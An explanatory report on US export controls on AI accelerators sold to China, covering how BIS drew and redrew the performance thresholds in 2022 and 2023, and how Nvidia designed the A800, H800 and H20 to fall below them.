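# US export controls on AI chips to China: where the line between leading-edge and older chips has been drawn

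## What is controlled, and what do "leading-edge" and "lagging" mean?

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain AI accelerators to China and some other countries. AI accelerators are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and the US company Nvidia sells the most widely used ones. Since 2022 the Biden and Trump administrations have used these controls to keep the most capable accelerators out of China while leaving some weaker or older ones open to sale, and they have moved the dividing line several times. The latest developments are a November 2026 rule on remote access (using chips in another country over a network) and chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill.

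### The licensing system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on four things: the item, the country of destination, the recipient, and what the recipient will do with it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled items. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, which describes them by performance rather than by product name. BIS also sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The recipient can make a licence necessary even when the chip is going to another country. A seller needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it does to ship one to the parent in Shanghai. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*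 (2026) describes the BIS guidance that confirmed this.

An export licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may revoke it without notice, according to the bureau's rules in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. Under the same rules, BIS checks the application and can refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have the right to review any application. A department then has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and if it sends no reasoned answer, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disagreements can be escalated through three interagency bodies and then to the president. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, which can exclude some delays, such as time BIS and the applicant spend negotiating conditions.

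Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse an export license application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, and Fenwick, a law firm, calls refusal in such cases "almost certain". Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits, though approval isn't guaranteed. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

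The licensing policy depends on where a chip is shipped from as well as which chip it is. An H200 shipped to China from the United States can get case-by-case review, but one shipped from a third country still faces a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy* (2026). A licence also does not guarantee a sale. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

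BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by notifying a named company in an "is informed" letter that a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia learned of the first AI chip controls this way, some weeks before the public rule. In August 2022 it disclosed to investors that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 to mainland China (*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, 2025).

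For a time, the published regulations included rules that BIS did not enforce. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May 2025 it announced by press release that it would not enforce the rule. The scheme's country quotas were still in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations, in June 2026 (*§ 742.6 Regional stability*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the press release counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS removed most of the scheme in November 2026, in its remote-access rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad predates the Diffusion Rule and applied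 throughout.

### Three properties of an accelerator

Three properties of a chip matter for the controls. Arithmetic speed is how many operations the chip can perform per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast it can move data to and from its memory, which in these products is mostly high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. BIS began to control HBM as a separate product in 2024, as part of a tightening that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) dates to December. The chip-to-chip connection, or interconnect, determines how quickly accelerators sharing a job can exchange results.

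The chip property that limits performance depends on the task. In training, the chip processes long stretches of text at once and reuses each piece of data many times after fetching it, so arithmetic speed is often the limit. Running a finished model has two phases. The chip first reads the user's whole prompt in parallel, which resembles training. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token it must fetch the model's parameters again, along with a stored record of everything already read and written. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that this second phase is inherently limited by memory.

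Engineers express the trade-off with what they call the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the job performs on each byte it fetches. For illustration, take a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second and a memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes a second. It needs 250 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. When it generates an answer for a single user, it fetches each two-byte parameter and does one multiplication and one addition with it, which is one operation per byte. The chip therefore runs at 4 trillion operations a second, or 0.4% of its peak. Doubling B would double the output, but doubling P would not change it. An operator can raise I by serving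 many users together, because each parameter fetched is then used for all of them. But each user's stored record is separate, and at long context it can be as large as the model itself, so memory bandwidth still limits that part of the work.

*SPAD* (2025) estimates the difference by simulating Nvidia's H100. Cutting the chip's memory bandwidth by about a quarter made prompt reading only 8% slower. Removing nearly 20% of its processing cores made answer writing only about 2% slower. The simulations cover only one chip, and the second result assumes that operators run the two phases on separate machines, but both results fit the formula.

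Training and running AI models both depend on interconnect, the links between chips, but in different ways. Training a large model takes a supercomputer's worth of chips that exchange large volumes of data, so the capacity of the links matters most. Before large language models, a data centre could usually run a model on a single chip. Today's models need several chips, which pass small messages so often that, according to Ma and Patterson, delay on the links matters more than capacity.

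A limit on arithmetic speed alone therefore restricts training more than answer writing. Memory bandwidth has also become more important since 2022, because newer "reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and all of that writing is memory-bound. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chip criteria BIS used from 2022 to 2025 did not include memory bandwidth. The January 2026 rule takes it into account.

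### Nvidia's generations

Nvidia groups its chips into generations, each with a new internal design. The A100, the first Ampere chip, was already shipping when NVIDIA (2020) announced it on 14 May 2020. Del Sozzo and colleagues date Hopper to 2022, Blackwell to 2024 and an improved version, Blackwell Ultra, to 2025. NVIDIA reported unveiling Rubin at the CES trade show at the start of 2026. In May, NVIDIA (2026) promised production shipments for the autumn. By 17 November, Rubin systems were shipping to CoreWeave, Google Cloud and other cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing.

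The A800, H800 and H20 belong to these generations. Nvidia made each one for China in response to a rule that barred exports of a better chip.

| Date | Chip | Generation | Intended market |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | A100 | Ampere | General |
| 2022 | H100, followed later by the H200 | Hopper | General |
| After the October 2022 rule | A800 | Ampere | China |
| After the October 2022 rule | H800 | Hopper | China |
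| After the October 2023 rule | H20 | Hopper | China |
| 2024 | B200 | Blackwell | General |
| 2025 | B300 | Blackwell Ultra | General |
| Autumn 2026 | Vera Rubin systems | Rubin | General |

Nvidia's data-centre chips have improved faster in arithmetic than in memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that from the mid-2000s to 2025, the chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 or 3.4 years to double. Over four years, that is roughly a sevenfold gain in arithmetic speed and a little more than a twofold gain in bandwidth. An ageing chip therefore falls behind in training sooner than in writing answers.

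### Two ways to lag

"Leading-edge" and "lagging" are terms used in debate, and no rule classifies chips by them. The regulations use control-list numbers and measured performance. When describing the chips covered by its January 2026 rule, BIS referred to the "Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips".

In debate, a leading-edge chip is usually one from the newest generation on sale, so the label moves when Nvidia releases a new generation. After discussing chip purchases with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, Trump said that they had not discussed Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Thirteen months later, Rubin was shipping and Blackwell was Nvidia's second-newest line. The legal line, by contrast, changes only when BIS changes it. The A100, for example,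 still needs a licence for China, although it is more than six years old and three generations behind.

A chip can lag because it is old or because its maker weakened it. The H200 is a full-strength Hopper chip that Nvidia sold to American customers, and it trails only because Blackwell and Rubin came after it. The H800, by contrast, was basically an H100 with slower links and less capacity for the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific computing. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20, also a Hopper chip, as specially designed to meet the US limits.

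The H20 and the H200 are both called "older chips" and come from the same generation, but the H200 is between six and seven times as fast by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of arithmetic speed that the rules use. That figure follows from a comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues, in which the B300's TPP was 23.6 times the H20's and 3.54 times the H200's. Both chips have presumably fallen further behind the leading edge since Rubin arrived. These ratios cover only peak arithmetic, so they overstate how far either chip trails in memory-bound work.

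In trade policy, "legacy chips" are semiconductors made with older manufacturing processes, such as those in cars and household appliances. The US worry about these chips is dependence on Chinese supply, which is a separate dispute from the export controls on AI chips. The term does not cover a "lagging" AI chip like the H200, which the January 2026 rule counts among "advanced-node" integrated circuits, those made with the most modern processes.

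### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia discloses that it can no longer export the A100 and H100 to mainland China | *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* |
| October 2022 | BIS publishes the first rule and creates ECCN 3A090 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the criteria, which now catch the A800 and H800 | Del Sozzo and colleagues; Becher |
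| December 2024 | BIS tightens the controls again and adds high-bandwidth memory | Del Sozzo and colleagues; *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| April 2025 | The government halts exports of the H20 and of the MI308, from Nvidia's rival AMD | *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Holland & Knight |
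| July 2025 | The government lets Nvidia and AMD resume those sales | Becher |
| August 2025 | News breaks that the government will take 15% of the proceeds | Becher |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi discuss chip purchases in South Korea | ABC News |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds for the United States | ABC News |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
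| January 2026 | Trump proclaims a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips | Covington |
| May 2026 | The Government Accountability Office finds that the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule | Holland & Knight |
| By June 2026 | BIS confirms that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence anywhere outside the United States | Crowell & Moring |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia issues a forecast that assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China | secwatch.observer |
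| 18 November 2026 | Bloomberg reports that Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China | Deccan Chronicle |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee and faces questions about chip smuggling | ABC News |

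## Where did the first line sit in 2022, and why there?

Three weeks before BIS published its first AI chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) told a summit on emerging technologies that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". AI accelerators are logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

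On a sliding scale, the line rises as newer chips come out. If the US aims to stay two generations ahead, for example, the A100 became acceptable to sell in 2024, when Blackwell became the second newer generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips. But if the US wants the largest possible lead, a better American chip doesn't justify releasing the A100, which can still do everything it could in 2020 and would still bring a Chinese buyer closer to the frontier. Trump administration officials returned to a version of the sliding scale in 2025.

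Sullivan also argued that, besides preventing transfers, controls could "over time degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities. He said the restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to put dishwasher chips into military equipment.

BIS stopped short of barring every useful chip, which Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" would require if taken literally. Thea Kendler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export administration, repeated that goal when briefing companies on the new rule. But she also said that BIS had drawn the controls narrowly, around the items and activities of greatest national security concern, so that they would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity" (Kendler 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). The position of the first line makes most sense as a product of both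 aims. BIS gave older chips no allowance for their age, but it set the threshold high enough to leave most of the chip trade unrestricted.

### The August letters

By the time Sullivan spoke, the government had restricted two companies. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that exporting the A100 and H100 to mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia now required a licence, effective immediately, according to the securities filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). The requirement also covered systems built around those chips and, Converge Digest reported, any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". BIS kept this two-part test in the public rule.

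AMD said it could no longer sell its MI250 to China but believed the MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

The likely legal basis was a provision on military use. Lowenstein Sandler (2022), a law firm, explained that BIS may require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military user in China, Russia or one of four other countries, but rarely does so. Nvidia estimated that the requirement put about $400 million of sales in one quarter at risk. Within days, the government allowed the transfers Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100 and let it keep supporting American users of the A100 until 1 March 2023, according to the follow-up filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

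Letters of this kind leave a gap because they bind only the companies that receive them. One question sent in for Kendler's briefing was about computer manufacturers, which build servers around these chips and had received no letters. Kendler declined to comment on whether BIS had issued any, and answered that the licence requirement in the October rule now applied.

### The two-part test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published that rule on 7 October 2022, and the entry for AI chips took effect two weeks later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mostly military reasons. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decision-making, run autonomous systems and improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited mass surveillance. Because China deliberately removes barriers between its civilian and military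 sectors, BIS did not try to separate harmless buyers from dangerous ones. It set a presumption of denial for the chips and defined them entirely by their technical properties. Kendler told companies that BIS had not tied the controls to any definition of artificial intelligence.

A chip fell under ECCN 3A090 if it met both of these conditions:

trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation ≥ 4,800

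total two-way transfer rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

The score multiplies a chip's speed by bit length because a chip handles short numbers faster than long ones, so its raw speed depends on the number format. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, both of which score 4,800. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest one counts. BIS later named this score TPP.

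Several details of the definition affect the result:

- The figures are theoretical peaks, and BIS takes the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A specification sheet is therefore the right place to check a chip against the test.
- Nvidia advertises double speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS counts only the ordinary, "dense" figure.
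- The transfer rate covers all of the chip's connections except those to volatile memory, the working memory in which a chip keeps data while it runs. High-bandwidth memory falls within that exception.
- A chip meets the conditions if it has these capabilities or if someone could program it to have them. A maker could not pass the test by switching off part of a chip in software that a customer could reverse.

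The A100 meets both conditions, and BIS seems to have set them with this chip in mind. Nvidia's datasheet lists 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, 4% above the threshold. The 16-bit figure of 312 trillion gives the same score. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between its accelerators, runs at 600 GB/s on the A100, exactly the number in the rule.

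The A800 computes as fast as the A100 but has slower links to other chips. Lenovo's customer guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an NVLink speed of 400 GB/s, and describes the link speed as the only difference from the A100.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Covered by ECCN 3A090 in 2022? |
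|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The Hopper rows show the fastest version of each chip, which mounts directly on a server board. The H100's figures can be checked against those of the H200, which has the same processor with more memory. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists the same 1,979 trillion operations and 900 GB/s. The H800 kept the H100's speed in the short number formats used for AI, but its link speed was reduced to 400 GB/s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained models on the H800. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* directs customers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau to the H800 instead of the H100.

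The rule's wording also covers each chip's standard PCIe connection to the rest of its server. Including it raises the totals to 664 GB/s for the A100, 464 for the A800, 1,028 for the H100 and 528 for the H800, but doesn't change any of the four results.

The scores also quantify the difference between the two goals in Sullivan's speech. When BIS wrote the rule, Nvidia's best chip scored 3.3 times the threshold of 4,800. The best chip of 2025 scored about 56,000, nearly twelve times the threshold, based on the ratio that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated between the B300 and the H200. The gap between the best chip and the threshold grows with every generation because the threshold is fixed, whereas a sliding threshold would have risen to keep the gap roughly constant.

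### Why near-equal chips passed

A chip needed a licence under ECCN 3A090 only if it met both conditions, so a maker could avoid the requirement by designing a chip that missed either one. Nvidia could have cut the A100's arithmetic speed by about 4% or slowed its links. The case for slowing the links was much stronger for the H100, because getting below 4,800 would have meant giving up about 70% of its arithmetic speed. Customers would notice that loss in almost every training job, while slower links would affect them only when chips exchange data.

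Nvidia needed a licence to sell the A100 to an ordinary Chinese customer but not to sell the H800, even though the H800's arithmetic score was more than three times as high. The test set no limit on how fast a chip could calculate if its links ran below 600 GB/s.

How much the slower links cost depends on how long the chips spend waiting for one another. Suppose that on the original chip a share *f* of each training step goes to waiting for data to cross NVLink. If the link speed falls from *a* to *b*, the step takes

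1 + f × (a/b − 1)

times as long. The cut from 600 to 400 GB/s makes this 1 + 0.5*f*, and the cut from 900 to 400 makes it 1 + 1.25*f*. With *f* at 10%, to take an illustrative figure, training slows by 5% on the A800 and by 12.5% on the H800. Programmers can reduce *f* by arranging for transfers to happen while the chip calculates.

In these systems, NVLink also carries only the traffic between accelerators inside one server. Data going to other servers leaves through the PCIe connection and a separate network. The A100 and A800 data sheets list the same PCIe speed, 64 GB/s, so Nvidia slowed the faster connections inside the server and left the slower ones between servers unchanged. Memory bandwidth was also the same, at about 2,000 GB/s, so a model small enough to run on one accelerator would have run equally well on either chip.

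Fortune (2024) later wrote that the compliant chips offered "the same advanced capabilities" as the barred ones. That is fair for a single A800, but overstated for large training runs and for the H800, which lost more than half of its link speed.

BIS seems to have included the link condition because it wrote the rule largely with supercomputers in mind, and a supercomputer is a large number of chips working on one job. Kendler said that the restrictions should apply only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence, and described the targets as chips with very high performance that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". The condition also exempted fast chips that were not designed for supercomputers. When BIS revised the test in October 2023, Nvidia told investors that the new criteria covered even the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

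BIS had other ways to restrict the weaker chips. Under the same rule, exporters needed a licence to supply chips for any supercomputer in China capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic within a specified physical volume. About 5,100 A800s running at their fastest 64-bit rate would reach that figure. BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List of foreign parties subject to extra licence requirements. Neither provision covered an ordinary Chinese internet company building a smaller or more spread-out cluster.

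BIS seems to have regarded the line as provisional. In the rule, it asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips, with comments due by 12 December 2022.

Nvidia's response to the test, the A800, was public before that deadline. On 8 November, Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters report in which an Nvidia spokesperson said the chip "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which matches the rule's language about programmable chips. The spokesperson said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. The rule dates from October, but Nvidia had known since August that the government would look at arithmetic and link speed together. The company declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. It had a strong commercial reason to move fast, since China had at times supplied as much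 as a quarter of its data-centre revenue, according to Fortune.

### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best-documented use of these chips is in training V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and trial runs. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

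DeepSeek's V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which process any given token. The parts sit on different chips, so training generates heavy traffic between chips. DeepSeek measured the usable one-way speed at about 160 GB/s over NVLink, which connects chips in the same server, and 50 GB/s over the network between servers. So even after Nvidia reduced NVLink's speed, it was more than three times as fast as the network, and the network would have been a bottleneck with H100s as well.

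DeepSeek's engineers worked around the limits mainly in software. They sent each token to at most four servers and scheduled transfers to overlap with calculation. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores (about 15%) to manage communication, though an H100 cluster would have needed some of those too. The link cut still constrained them in at least one way. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says they avoided tensor parallelism, a common method of splitting single calculations across several chips, because it was inefficient at the H800's reduced NVLink speed.

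An earlier DeepSeek project offers similar evidence. The company's paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, using the version that plugs into a standard expansion slot, without the full NVLink network of Nvidia's own systems. It reports performance close to that of Nvidia's fully linked A100 servers at about half the cost.

These are DeepSeek's own descriptions of its work, and it did not also train V3 on H100s, so they don't show exactly how much the H800's slower links hampered training. They do show that a Chinese laboratory with a modest number of H800s could train a model close to what was then the frontier. Nvidia had designed the H800 to pass the 2022 test, and DeepSeek published V3 fourteen months after BIS closed off further sales of the chip.

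## Why was the line redrawn in 2023, and how did the H20 stay below it?

The rule that ended sales of the A800 and H800 came out on 17 October 2023 and took effect a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the rule that it had kept studying the 2022 controls and had learned that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

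Officials had argued for months about where to put the new threshold, according to four former officials in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). One source said that the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three agencies involved rejected this, although Raimondo supported other parts of the tightening. A former senior Commerce official thought Nvidia had wasted its influence by opposing any line at all, when it might have had some say in where it went. The best chip Nvidia could sell freely to China after the new rule scored less than half the A800's 4,992 on the government's measure of arithmetic speed.

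### Dropping the connection test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the second half of the 2022 test, the condition on chip-to-chip speed. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. According to an explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this condition. Without the speed condition, the old arithmetic threshold of 4,800 was enough to catch both the A800 and the H800.

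BIS contradicted itself about the transfer rate. When a commenter asked how to calculate it, BIS replied in the rule's preamble that it was keeping the parameter in ECCN 3A090. But the new entry has no transfer rate condition, and BIS confirmed in the press release that it had removed it. A transfer rate remains in ECCN 3A991, a separate entry with much lighter restrictions.

### Total processing performance and performance density

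Commenters had also complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", so two people could score the same chip differently. BIS settled this by counting multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Most of the work of training or running a language model consists of such steps. The score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is:

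TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually matches the speed on a data sheet. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of their scores. As in 2022, the score excludes the extra speed from skipping zeros and uses the number format that gives the highest result.

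BIS then added a measure of how much arithmetic a chip does for its size:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The density calculation includes only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing processes. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's density by packaging it with memory or with cheap silicon from an older process.

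BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from combining many small data-centre chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. Suppose a maker splits a design with a TPP of 6,000 and an 800-square-millimetre die into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 2,000, far below the 4,800 limit, but a customer who buys all three gets the same total arithmetic. TPP and die area shrink in proportion, so the density stays at 7.5. A density limit therefore covers small chips that a TPP limit alone would not.

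The upper density threshold, 5.92, seems to follow from the old TPP threshold. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has that density if its die measures 811 square millimetres, about the size of the H100's. So a chip that large reaches both thresholds at nearly the same TPP, while a smaller chip reaches the density threshold first.

Density matters only for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. If the maker in the example split its design into four chips instead of three, each would score 1,500 and need no licence under this entry, however dense it was. BIS presumably accepted this because a system built from many weak chips needs more time and power to move data between them.

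### The two tiers

BIS divided ECCN 3A090 into two tiers, and a chip falls into a tier if it meets either of that tier's conditions.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
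| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 | Notification |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 | Notification |

BIS described the chips in the lower tier as less powerful, but said "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use them to train large AI systems. A seller can ship them to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment under that order. BIS and the other export-control agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the sale. If none of them objects, the seller receives a confirmation number and may ship. Otherwise, it has to apply for a licence. The exception does not cover military buyers or military uses.

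Chips for consumers get easier treatment. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside the entry if its TPP is below 4,800, and qualifies for notification if its TPP is at or above that. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card therefore came under the rule without facing the near-ban on the H800. In 2022 BIS had defined the chips purely by their technical properties, but under the 2023 rule the intended market could determine which procedure applied.

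The rule also extended the presumption of denial to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo. BIS began requiring licences for exports to some other countries through which chips might reach China, with a presumption of approval. After reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, it also created the worldwide licence requirement for companies headquartered in China.

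### How Nvidia designed the H20

Nvidia had replacements ready before the rule took effect. On 9 November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that the company already had samples of three new chips for China: the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was the most important of them for large language models. Its fastest 8-bit rate is 296 trillion operations a second, and its die measures about 814 square millimetres:

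TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 therefore falls well below the upper tier and just below the lower one. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is about 9% below 3.2. Nvidia could sell it to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence or notification.

The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* show that the other two chips meet the export limits in different ways.

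| | H100 | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 | 239 | 193 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 1,912 | 1,544 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | 609 | – |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | Not tested below a TPP of 1,600 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 864 | 300 |
| Tier | Upper | None | None | None |

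The H20 is just under the TPP limit of 2,400, the L20 just under the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 just under the floor of 1,600. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

Nvidia made the H20 by starting from the H100's design and disabling a large part of it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* compares the H20 with the top version of the H100. The H20 has 59% of the cores but 15% of the 8-bit arithmetic speed, so the missing cores explain only part of the drop. Each remaining core must do 8-bit arithmetic at about a quarter of the H100's rate.

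BIS divides TPP by the area of the whole die, including the disabled parts, which helps the H20 stay below the line. If its die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres, the H20 would have reached a density of 3.2 with the same TPP and entered the lower tier of controls. The density rule thus did some of what BIS intended, because Nvidia could not offer Chinese customers a small, efficient chip with this TPP and had to use as much silicon in each H20 as in an H100.

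Nvidia also gave the H20 the H100's full chip-to-chip speed. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists its NVLink connection at 900 GB/s, versus 400 GB/s for the A800. The 2022 rules restricted chips partly for their link speed, but the October 2023 rules dropped that test. Compared with the H800 that Chinese customers had been buying, the H20 was much slower at arithmetic but more than twice as fast at exchanging data inside a server.

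Patel and colleagues had expected mass production of the H20 before the end of 2023, but the launch was delayed, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia would supply the chip only in small batches until the second quarter of 2024. Wccftech put the price at around $12,000.

### What the test left out

Neither TPP nor density depends on memory, and the H20's memory holds 20% more data than the H100's and delivers it 19% faster. For a chip used mainly to generate answers, better memory can matter more than the loss of arithmetic speed.

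The roofline formula can roughly estimate when the H20 is faster than the H100. It says a chip's achievable speed is the lower of its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth × operations per byte. The H20 needs 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the H100 needs about 590. If a model stores each parameter in one byte, generating a token takes two operations per byte for each user served at the same time. With up to 37 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips and the H20 is 19% faster. The H100 catches up at about 44 users and then pulls ahead, because the H20 is by then limited by its arithmetic speed.

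This calculation ignores the stored record of each user's conversation. Long records add memory traffic without adding much arithmetic, so they extend the range in which the H20 is faster. The H20 can also hold more of these records because its memory is larger. Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which is plausible for small groups of users or long conversations but not for every workload. When a chip reads a long prompt, for example, the limit is usually arithmetic speed, and the H100's is nearly seven times the H20's.

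Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese accelerator, has a TPP of more than 5,000, over twice the H20's, according to TechPowerUp. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the H20 performed better in practice because of its memory. Nvidia's software also made the H20 attractive. Tom's Hardware reported that most large Chinese cloud companies relied on that software and bought billions of dollars' worth of H20 systems.

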